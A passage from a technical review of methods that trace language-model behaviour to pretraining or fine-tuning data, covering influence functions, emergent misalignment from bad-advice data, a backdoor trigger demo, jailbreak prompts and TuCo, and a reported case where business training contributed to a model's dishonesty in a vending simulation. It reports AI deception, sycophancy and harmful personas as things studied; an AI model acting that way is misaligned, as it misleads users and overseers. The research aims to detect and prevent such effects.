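| Bad behaviour added | 50.8% | 26.9% | −23.9 |
| Good behaviour added | 9.2% | 13.2% | +4.0 |

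In these results, going from ordinary text without post-training to good-behaviour documents with post-training lowers the rate by 31.5 points. The Shapley division credits 28.6 of them to the documents and 2.9 to post-training. The 2.9 is an average, since post-training lowered the rate by 9.8 points in one model and raised it by 4.0 in the other.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier for post-training to correct. But when they added the bad-behaviour documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the rate was 73.5% before post-training and 45.7% after, worse than with ordinary text. They attribute the rise in the last row of the table to post-training safety data that dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

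Results like these are the main objection to dividing credit between stages. If the same post-training can lower a rate by 24 points or raise it by 4, its share has no single value, and calculating one requires choosing how to assign the interaction between the stages. The objection is correct for shares, but we can still measure the effect of changing one stage while keeping the other fixed. Adding good-behaviour documents to pretraining, and keeping this post-training, lowered the rate by 21.7 points. A developer choosing pretraining text could use that number without dividing credit.

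Researchers can also test whether a model's habits follow its base model or its fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* does this by swapping the instruction datasets of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number in a question affect the answer.

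Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates similar models from dissimilar ones, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so the groups overlapped a great deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. Llama 2 and Mistral models of about the same size showed the same pattern, which makes size an unlikely explanation.

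### Leaving out part of the pretraining data

Researchers can find out which pretraining data a fine-tuned model depends on by leaving some of it out and repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2023), Jain, Salman and colleagues did this with image classifiers, which are small enough to pretrain thousands of times. They pretrained 7,540 models on random halves of ImageNet and adapted each one to new tasks, usually by training only a new final layer. They then compared models pretrained with and without each ImageNet class to estimate its influence on the prediction for a test image, much as Feldman and Zhang had estimated memorisation.

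They removed whole classes rather than single images because they expected each class to represent a whole concept and its removal to have a more measurable effect. They removed many classes at once because removing just one might have little effect. For example, ImageNet has classes for more than 100 dog breeds, and a model can learn about dogs from any of them.

Removing the most harmful pretraining classes raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from 83.4% to 87.6% on recognising pets. On most of the other nine tasks, the gain was about one point or less. These figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best results over different numbers of removed classes. Keeping only the classes that looked relevant to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy to 75.5%, so a person's guess about relevance was a poor guide. In one case, the adapted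 model often mistook a photograph of a dog for a horse, and it did so less often after Jain and colleagues removed the class "sorrel horse" from pretraining.

Repeating this with large language models would take too much compute to be practical. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of high-end GPU time, even though their models were small by current standards.

### Multi-stage influence functions

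Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, estimate the effect of removing a pretraining example without repeating either stage. In the simpler case, fine-tuning freezes the pretrained weights W and trains only a new final part of the network, with weights V. The derivation applies the reasoning behind an ordinary influence function twice:

1. Removing one of N pretraining examples moves the pretrained weights by ΔW, which is the part for W of (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z). Here H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss and L(z) is the loss on the removed example.
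2. Fine-tuning had brought the slope of its own loss to zero for every weight in V. The shift in W disturbs those slopes by CΔW, where C is a table of how much each slope for V changes as each weight in W moves.
3. To bring the slopes back to zero, V has to move by ΔV = −H_V⁻¹CΔW, where H_V is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss for the weights in V.
4. The predicted change in the behaviour measure is the gradient for W times ΔW plus the gradient for V times ΔV.

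Language models usually continue to train all their weights, and then this derivation fails. If fine-tuning has a single minimum and reaches it, the starting point has no effect at all. The one-weight model, for instance, settles at 1.01 wherever it starts. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that fine-tuning minimises its loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. With a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance, a shift Δθ₀ in the pretrained weights becomes

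Δθ ≈ α(H_F + αI)⁻¹Δθ₀

where H_F is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and αI adds α to its diagonal. In a direction with curvature h, the share of the shift that survives is α/(h + α), so pretraining differences persist where the fine-tuning loss is flat and disappear where it is steep.

Developers rarely use such a penalty, and shifts survive because fine-tuning stops early. In the one-weight model, ten steps multiply any shift in the starting weight by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and thirty steps by 0.04. Setting α to 0.54 would reproduce the result for ten steps. The value that Chen and colleagues used, equivalent to 0.02 here, would predict that only 2% of the shift survives. α therefore has to stand in for the length of the run, and the derivation does not determine its value.

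The tests of this method used small image networks, pretrained on some categories and fine-tuned on 5,000 images from the others. The correlation between predicted and observed changes in loss was 0.62 and 0.47 in two tests with frozen weights, and 0.40 when fine-tuning updated all the weights. Ignoring curvature reduced the 0.47 to 0.17. The observed changes came from restarting both stages from the already trained weights and continuing for a limited number of steps. The correlations therefore measure agreement with the effect of further training, which can differ a great deal from the effect of retraining from scratch.

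Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences this small could be due to chance. The average size of the scores fell from 0.22 to 0.15 with three times as many fine-tuning examples and steps. This fits the one-weight model, in which longer fine-tuning reduces the starting point's influence more.

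### The version for language models

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalised formula to models with up to about 3 billion weights. It uses EK-FAC for both Hessians and computes scores only for pretraining texts close in meaning to the question.

Bao and colleagues' formula assumes that the fine-tuned weights stay near the pretrained ones. In two pairs of models, the two sets of weights differed by at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. With α at 0.0001, the penalty would have added only 0.018 and 0.005 to final training losses of 1.61 and 0.82. They take this as support for the assumption. But a penalty that barely affects the loss can't have kept the weights close to their starting point, and the formula derives all of its pretraining influence from that penalty.

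They also drop the factor α at the front, because they only need to rank the pretraining examples. Without α, the scores of pretraining and fine-tuning examples aren't comparable, so they can't be used to tell which stage mattered more. Restoring α wouldn't give each stage's share of the credit either, because the scores of all the pretraining examples add up to zero after a fully converged run, as they do for an ordinary influence function.

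None of their tests reran training. On a tiny language model with a single training stage, EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a slower iterative solver. This shows how well EK-FAC computes the formula but not whether the formula is right. They then asked BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million weights, questions such as where a person was born, and tested whether each method could pick out sentences stating the answer. Even the best results were far from perfect, but with very little damping, the multi-stage scores did better than single-stage influence functions, gradient similarity and word matching. With damping of 0.0001, their advantage over the other gradient methods nearly disappeared.

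Sindlinger and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations on pretraining data for not checking that high-scoring examples have the property in question. The test with factual questions does check this, but it doesn't show that the model would lose the fact without those sentences. In another example, the model dolly-v2-3b produced the answer that fortune cookies come from China. According to the highest-scoring Wikipedia article, they are not a Chinese tradition, and a similar cookie existed in Japan in the nineteenth century. The article is clearly relevant, but it contradicts the answer, and its score doesn't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused the mistake.

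### Skipping a whole stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate the effect of a whole training stage, defined as how much behaviour would change if the stage's updates had not happened but every later stage had still gone ahead. In the bad advice example, this gives 55 points for fine-tuning and 60 for pretraining. The effects don't have to add up to the total.

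Their method estimates the effect of removing each update on its own, using the same kind of calculation as unrolled differentiation, and adds up these estimates over the stage. This has the same weakness as adding up the effects of single examples. In the one-weight model, the estimates for the ten fine-tuning steps add up to 0.39, but skipping all ten lowers the final weight by 0.66, because no other steps are left to compensate.

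Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with reruns that skipped one of three stages. For a Gemma 3 language model trained to recognise toxic comments, the correlations across test examples were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages in order. For a network trained on photographs of faces, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. The method can often identify the test examples that a stage affected most. But a correlation within one stage wouldn't reveal an error like 0.39 in place of 0.66, or show whether the method ranks the stages correctly.

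They also prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps after a stage begins, which makes pretraining the hardest stage to assess. The method needs a record of the whole training run, and they leave open whether it can be used on large models. When fine-tuning is the last stage, a developer doesn't need an estimate, because testing the base model gives the exact answer.

### Splitting each layer's output

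Testing both models gives the effect of fine-tuning on average behaviour. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how strongly fine-tuning affects the computation for one particular prompt. Their measure, the Tuning Contribution, uses the fact that a language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to it. They compute the score as follows:

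1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt. At each layer, give the current hidden state to the same layer of the base model as well.
2. Call the base layer's output the pretraining component, P. Call the fine-tuned layer's output minus P the fine-tuning component, F.
3. Add P + F to the hidden state and go on to the next layer.
4. At the last token of the prompt, add up P over all layers, and do the same for F. Then compute

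TuCo = |ΣF| / (|ΣP| + |ΣF|)

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of all the numbers in the list. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The components add up exactly to what the fine-tuned model computed, but they don't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1. The first layer adds 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model. The second layer, which fine-tuning didn't change, adds a copy of its input. The hidden state therefore goes from 1 to 3 to 6 in the fine-tuned model, and from 1 to 2 to 4 in the base model. The fine-tuning component is 1 and the pretraining component is 1 + 3 = 4, so TuCo is 0.2. But the final states differ by 2, because the second layer also copied the extra 1 that fine-tuning had added, and TuCo counts that copy as part of the pretraining component.

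Nuti and colleagues prove that the two models' final hidden states are close if the fine-tuning component is small enough relative to the pretraining component at every layer. However, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it guarantees very little for a model with dozens of layers.

Their experiments give better reasons to take the measure seriously. In eight of nine models with up to 13 billion weights, TuCo scored chat prompts higher than ordinary web text and separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.89, as expected for models that learned to chat in fine-tuning. The researchers also showed that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, by multiplying it by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the models answered questions about personality, politics and religion. When they chose the factor that most reduced a model's agreement with a set of statements, agreement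 fell by 2.8 to 25.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

Prompts designed to get around a model's safety training tended to have lower TuCo scores than ordinary harmful requests, and in most of the models the scores were lower still when such prompts succeeded. This would fit the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper around pretrained abilities, and that some inputs can weaken the wrapper. But TuCo measures the size of the change from fine-tuning, not its effect on the reply. Even a small change can turn a refusal into an answer, and the reply can stay the same despite a large one. In one test, a Llama 2 model's prompt contained a growing number of example refusals before a harmless question. TuCo kept rising with more examples even after the model's next token had stopped changing.

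## Tracing an unexpected behaviour to its fine-tuning examples

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can show that fine-tuning caused a behaviour, but not which examples were responsible. The examples are especially hard to find when the behaviour has no obvious connection to the data, as in emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona explanation

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to a summary by Paulo and colleagues, other researchers then produced the same effect with incorrect medical advice and with records of models exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The effect appeared in several model families, and even rank-1 LoRA matrices were enough to produce it. Versions of the same datasets without these flaws had no comparable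 effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it.

One explanation is that the base model had already learned to imitate a harmful character, or persona, and fine-tuning strengthened it. Such a character would write bad career advice, so strengthening the persona lowers the loss on the whole dataset. It also affects replies on other subjects.

The gradient overlaps described earlier show how this could work. Suppose one weight controls the persona and another controls only career advice. If the gradient is (3, 1) for bad career advice and (3, 0) for bad advice on other subjects, a training step on career advice changes the other subjects by 9 units for every 10 units of change in career advice. If earlier training had left the persona weight with much less effect, so that the gradients were (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), the other subjects would change by 0.25 units for every 1.25, or only 2 for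 every 10.

Several findings fit this explanation. Betley and colleagues' models did not become broadly misaligned when the prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching. Models fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if that century were the present. Miles Wang and others found internal features that seem to represent an "evil" persona, and could raise or lower misalignment by changing them. They could not remove the misalignment completely, so these features may be only part of the cause. The explanation also doesn't predict which of several thousand pieces of bad advice will strengthen the persona most.

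### Turning judged replies into a gradient

A judge's verdict on a reply has no gradient, but the average score over all possible replies does. If the model gives reply r with probability p(r) and the judge gives that reply the score s(r), the average score is the sum of p(r)s(r) over all replies, and its gradient is

sum of p(r) × s(r) × ∇log p(r)

because the gradient of p(r) equals p(r) times the gradient of its logarithm. This is itself an average over replies, so a sample of replies is enough to estimate it. Paulo and colleagues estimated it from the misaligned model's judged replies, using the software from Quirke and colleagues described earlier. The software weights the gradient of each reply's log-probability by the reply's centred score, which is its score minus the average for that question, and adds up the results.

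Suppose four replies to a question score 8, 7, 2 and 1. Subtracting their average, 4.5, gives them weights of 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Moving the model's parameters in the direction of the weighted sum makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely. Moving them in the opposite direction leads towards misalignment.

Centring removes what good and bad replies have in common, such as being in English or giving advice at all. Without it, an example could score highly just for teaching the model to give advice. Centring also means that a question whose replies all get the same score contributes nothing.

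The resulting gradient describes the average score, but the main result is the share of replies that score below 3. A reply that falls from 9 to 5 lowers the average without changing the share. Paulo and colleagues report qualitatively the same results when they used the average instead.

They then compared this gradient with the gradient of each training example at the final checkpoint, using only the LoRA weights. They did this once with EK-FAC and once with the cosine similarity between compressed gradients.

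### Removing the most and least influential advice

Paulo and colleagues tested the scores by removing a fifth of the bad career advice examples (1,180 of 5,900) and fine-tuning Olmo 3 again from the same base model. For comparison, they used WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether questions and replies are harmful.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
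| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

With 12 runs per condition, the differences between the influence conditions are unlikely to be noise. Even if the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of only 2 points, far smaller than the gap of almost 15 points between removing the least and the most influential examples. Paulo and colleagues found gaps in the same direction for bad advice about cars and education, with EK-FAC performing slightly better than gradient similarity.

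The scores also distinguished between examples in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten groups by influence and trained on each group separately, more influential groups generally produced more misalignment, with a few exceptions. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top group than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom group.

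They also ruled out some simpler explanations. Repeating some of the remaining examples to give every run the same number of gradient steps hardly changed the results. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing. The scores also reflected more than peculiarities of the test questions. Rankings based on only 22 of the 44 questions worked about as well on the full set, and rankings based on safety questions also worked for questions about the model's opinions.

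However, removing the most influential fifth of the examples did very little to repair the model. A developer who did this would have found examples that matter more than others, but the model would still be badly misaligned.

### Harmful examples and influential examples

WildGuard did worse than the influence scores partly because its labels didn't distinguish between the examples of career advice. It correctly classified them all as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues had to rank the examples by how confident it was. They acknowledge that WildGuard was not calibrated for this and that a better harmfulness score may exist. The influence scores also had an advantage because they used the model's gradients and its replies to test questions, while WildGuard used only the training examples.

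In a second experiment, half of the data was good advice. WildGuard separated the bad examples from the good ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard scored as most harmful, even though WildGuard's selection contained more bad advice. As in Sun and colleagues' tests, a method's accuracy at labelling examples was a poor predictor of how well it found the influential ones. Because the difference in misalignment was small, a developer who only wanted to clean up a mixed dataset would do about as well with the classifier, which needs no gradients.

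A reader might guess some of the ranking from the examples. One of the ten most influential told someone returning to work after a three-year break to claim they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommended a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. Paulo and colleagues had a language model grade the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the vulnerability of the person asking. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by EK-FAC score. The researchers found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

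### Training on a twentieth of the data

Examples with low influence can still cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the career advice (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. Training on a more influential 5% could raise the misalignment rate to 60%, but even the least influential 5% produced a rate of about 20%, far above the base model's.

The effects of the examples are far from additive in these results. Removing the least influential fifth of the data raised the rate by almost 10 points. If effects were additive, training the base model on that fifth alone would lower the rate by about 10 points, to below zero. But Paulo and colleagues found that training on low-influence examples alone still misaligned the model. The same advice can make a good model worse when used alone, and dilute the effect of worse advice when mixed with it.

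The scores can be useful without predicting the size of an effect. Cosine similarity discards the length of the gradients, so it can't predict a change in percentage points to compare with a rerun. Even EK-FAC, which in principle estimates a size, accounted for only 9% of the variation between reruns in Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test. But that test used random subsets, which all contain a similar mix of examples. Paulo and colleagues compared the two ends of a ranking, where the difference is greatest and errors in the scores of single examples partly cancel over a group of 1,180. Their experiments support using the scores to sort the data, but not to make claims such as "these 300 examples caused 12 points of the misalignment".

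Training on only 1% of the data had little effect at first, mainly because the run was too short. With 59 examples in batches of 16, one pass takes 4 steps, and Paulo and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, so training ended before the rate reached its full value. When they repeated the examples for about 100 passes to match the length of a full run, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% barely raised it. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't repeat examples this many times, but the result shows that a few dozen examples can be enough to cause most of the misalignment.

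Part of the difference between high and low scores comes from how well the model learned to give bad career advice. It gave bad answers to about 95% of career questions after training on the full dataset, but to slightly under 80% after training on only the least influential fifth. A set of examples that teaches the narrow task less well would probably also cause fewer bad answers on other subjects, even if it had no special connection to a harmful persona. A fairer comparison would train on each set until the model gave bad career advice equally often, then compare its answers to other questions.

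### Different models, different examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion weights. All ten became more misaligned after training on the bad advice, and for each model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples differed between models. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations.

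Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement between models. Reruns confirmed that these differences matter. When Paulo and colleagues filtered the data for Olmo 3 using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the gap in results between removing the least and the most influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo 3's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally did best with their own scores.

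We should expect this if the base model determines how training on one subject affects others. But models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families, and scores transferred better in one direction than the other. Scores from the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model recovered only half of the gap for the 7-billion-weight one. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the scores, since nobody knows the true influence of each example. A list of dangerous examples from one model gives developers a useful starting point for another, but computing new scores works better.

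### Attributing a concept instead of a reply

An influence score for a particular reply also reflects that reply's wording. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a user asks about revenge, and the model recommends buying a weapon and mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions point to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

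Their alternative is to attribute the trait itself. Let a(x) be the model's internal activity at one layer when it processes the text x. Researchers can find a direction v in this activity that corresponds to a trait such as being "evil", so that the dot product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. (The same directions can help forecast the effects of a dataset before training.) Concept Influence uses the ordinary influence formula but replaces the gradient of the reply's loss with the gradient of v · a(x):

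score of z = ∇[v · a(x)] · H⁻¹∇L(z)

In the revenge example, this pointed to training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two much faster methods through a series of simplifications:

1. Leave out the Hessian.
2. Assume that any change in activity on a training example carries over unchanged to the test question. The score then depends only on how far the example pushes the activity along v.
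3. Estimate that push by comparing the activity on the training answer with the activity on the model's own answer to the same question. This gives the projection difference, v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)].
4. Drop the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(training answer). They call this the vector filter.

Suppose a training answer measures 0.8 on the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 0.7. The vector filter gives the example a high score of 0.8, but the projection difference is only 0.1, so the example would teach the model little it doesn't already do.

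The second simplification drastically assumes that the gradients of every pair of texts overlap equally, but how far a change spreads from one text to another depends on that overlap. The fast methods should therefore work best when the training data resembles the test questions, and Kowal and colleagues' experiments support this.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems, mixing each with an equal amount of sound data. They ranked the examples by each method, removed those at the top or bottom and fine-tuned again. A judge then scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how evil or sycophantic they were. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The fast methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter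 sometimes failed completely on the maths data. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped.

Half the examples in each dataset were good, so a method could do well here just by separating them from the bad ones. WildGuard did this almost perfectly on Paulo and colleagues' mixed dataset. It is also unsurprising that training on the top 10% or 20% gave a more evil model than training on the full mixture. Ranking examples that are all bad, as Paulo and colleagues did with the career advice, is a harder test.

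Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter. The times for the two influence methods exclude estimating and inverting the Hessian, so the gap between them and the two faster methods is larger than these figures show. The faster methods can also run on the base model, before any fine-tuning.

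Kowal and colleagues also tried removing groups of related examples. They grouped texts that shared a feature, such as a mention of conspiracy theories, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. They then removed every example in the most influential groups. On the opinions data, removing groups chosen by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions. Removing whole groups also reduces the problem of redundant examples.

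The methods also did fairly well on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Training on any 5% of the data would probably raise the evil score less than training on all of it, because the run is shorter. All the evil scores were also very low.

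These methods all require an investigator to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to remove this requirement in a small demonstration. They trained a model with 33 million weights to write hostile text whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, on ordinary data and on data with the trigger, and selected the features that were new. When they used these features as the concepts for ranking training examples, the examples containing the trigger ranked well above the others, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, a trigger followed by repeated abuse is a very distinctive pattern, and a gradual rise in dishonesty would probably be much harder to find this way.

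### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers rarely publish cases in which they traced a commercial model's bad behaviour to part of its training, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes one. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had received training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

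To explain how it found the cause, Anthropic says only that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment. It doesn't name an attribution method, describe a comparison between models trained with and without the business training, or give the size of the effect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause as a dataset whose effect was discovered after deployment, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the cause was a dataset or when the effect was discovered. The word "environments" suggests reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts at a task. If so, there would be no fixed set of answers to rank by influence, and the natural thing to remove would be a whole environment.

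The published evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. When Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8, it found no clear cases of the concerning behaviour it had seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7, finishing with $5,787 at one effort setting and $2,992 at a higher one, compared with $7,971 and $10,937. Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating, which one would expect after removing training in those skills.

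This comparison can't isolate the effect of the business training, because Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Results from other models also weaken the inference. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had also been deceptive in the simulation, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards those earlier models. Either these models had received similar training, which Andon Labs does not report, or the same behaviour can have other causes. Anthropic claims only that the business training contributed.

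A stronger test would train one checkpoint with and without the business tasks, keeping everything else the same. Anthropic may have done this privately. One run of each kind might not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that the surprising side effects of some datasets did not recur when they repeated the fine-tuning. A developer should therefore check that repeating the fine-tuning on the same data reproduces an unexpected behaviour before searching for the examples behind it.

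## Forecasting behaviour from a dataset before fine-tuning

Most developers would rather learn about side effects before fine-tuning than trace them afterwards to the examples that caused them. Researchers have tried to forecast them from the base model's internal activity on the dataset, from the judgement of people or language models that read the dataset, and from dataset statistics combined with a short trial run.

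Instead of forecasting, a developer can fine-tune the model, test it and discard it if the results are bad. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, on two of their datasets in only 28 and 42 minutes on one graphics processor. A forecast is therefore most useful when a developer has many candidate datasets, a much larger model, or a reason not to create a misbehaving model at all. Testing a fine-tuned model is also subject to error because results vary between random seeds, by 9 percentage points in the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found.

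### Projecting the data onto a trait

In 2025, Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, trait directions like those Kowal and colleagues used to rank single examples. To forecast the effect of a whole dataset, a developer can average the projection difference over all its answers, comparing them with either the base model's own replies or a matched dataset that lacks the suspected flaw. A positive score for dishonesty suggests that training will make the model more dishonest, but it doesn't predict what share of replies will be dishonest.

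*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Runjin Chen and others found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. This supports the idea that persona vectors capture the traits. But researchers measure this movement after training, and forecasting the behaviour beforehand requires predicting it from the dataset.

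Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how well the data alone predict misalignment. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and sorted each subject's answers into five levels of wrongness, making 20 datasets. Although none of the answers was harmful, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned replies to over 60% of unrelated questions after training on the most wrong mathematics answers, compared with 4% after training on the least wrong.

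They then projected all 20 datasets onto eight trait directions in a smaller Qwen model, before any fine-tuning. Within a subject, the dishonesty score usually rose with the level of wrongness, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But across all 20 datasets, the dishonesty score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the misalignment measured after training, because the four subjects had different baselines. The machiavellianism score had a correlation of 0.78, but a developer would have needed to know in advance which of the eight traits to trust.

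A second experiment compared two datasets for each of 12 false claims. The answers in the first came from a model told to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. The answers in the second came from a model that had read a coherent account of a world where the claim was true. For all 12 claims, the first dataset caused more misalignment on the main set of questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also screened the datasets for seven of the claims. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any of these datasets. Both versions scored higher than true answers for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and their scores were similar to each other.

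They conclude that persona vectors cannot be used to tell the two versions apart. In their own results, however, the sycophancy score was clearly higher for the more harmful version on all seven facts. They suspect this reflects the instruction to assert the claim and would not recur in data written another way. Either way, nobody would have picked sycophancy beforehand as the trait to watch.

A simpler forecast used the probability that the base model gave to the wrong answers relative to the right ones. Within each subject, the lower this relative probability, the more misaligned the model was on the main questions after training on the wrong answers, with a correlation above 0.8. Each subject had only five levels of wrongness, so one such correlation could be due to chance, but all four subjects showed the same pattern. This forecast applies only to data that contradict something the model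 has already learned.

### Adding the dataset's average to the base model

Wang and colleagues try to imitate the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), has four steps:

1. Run the base model on each training example and record the hidden state at every layer for the last token.
2. Average these over the examples, which gives one vector h for each layer.
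3. Ask the base model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is. While it answers, add αh to the hidden state at each layer, where the number α sets the strength.
4. Sample many replies and count how often the behaviour appears. This rate is the forecast.

Researchers often steer a model by adding a trait direction to its activations in this way. They usually compute that direction as the difference between activations on examples with and without the trait, so anything the two groups share cancels out. MDF subtracts nothing, so h also contains whatever the examples share with text in general.

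The main test used datasets that pass on a preference through subliminal learning, without mentioning the preferred thing. The results for Qwen3-14B, in percent of replies, were:

| Preference | Base model | After fine-tuning | Forecast | Actual change | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | +89.0 | +12.6 |
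| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| New York | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | −72.4 | +7.2 |

Wang and colleagues say that MDF reliably captures the direction and magnitude of the changes. Its forecasts for pandas and the UK were close, but all four forecast changes lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. The average error is 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change.

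The choice of α makes MDF's results look better than they are. Each reported result is the best one from a range of α values between 0 and 8, rather than the result for a value fixed in advance. "Best" seems to mean the highest rate of the behaviour. In a test with ordinary instruction data, for example, fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe replies from 40.75% to 44.85%. MDF gave 46.9% at α = 1 and 52.1% at α = 2, and the reported result was 52.1%, even though 46.9% was closer to the fine-tuned model's rate. Since α = 0 always reproduces the base model, picking the highest rate can never produce a forecast below the base model's rate.

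Fine-tuning on a neutral control dataset lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. Fine-tuning itself therefore accounts for a change of −75.0 points, and the content of the suspicious dataset for +2.6. The forecast of +7.2 has the right sign for the effect of the content, but it misses the large overall drop that a user would notice.

Wang and colleagues treated changes below a threshold as no change but did not report the threshold, so their results on neutral datasets don't show how often MDF raises false alarms. Another result suggests that MDF sometimes only disturbs the model. For instruction data that discussed safety, the unsafe rate rose from 40.75% to 47.25% when they added h at α = 2, and to 48% when they subtracted it at the same strength. If h carried the effect of the data, subtracting it should have lowered the rate.

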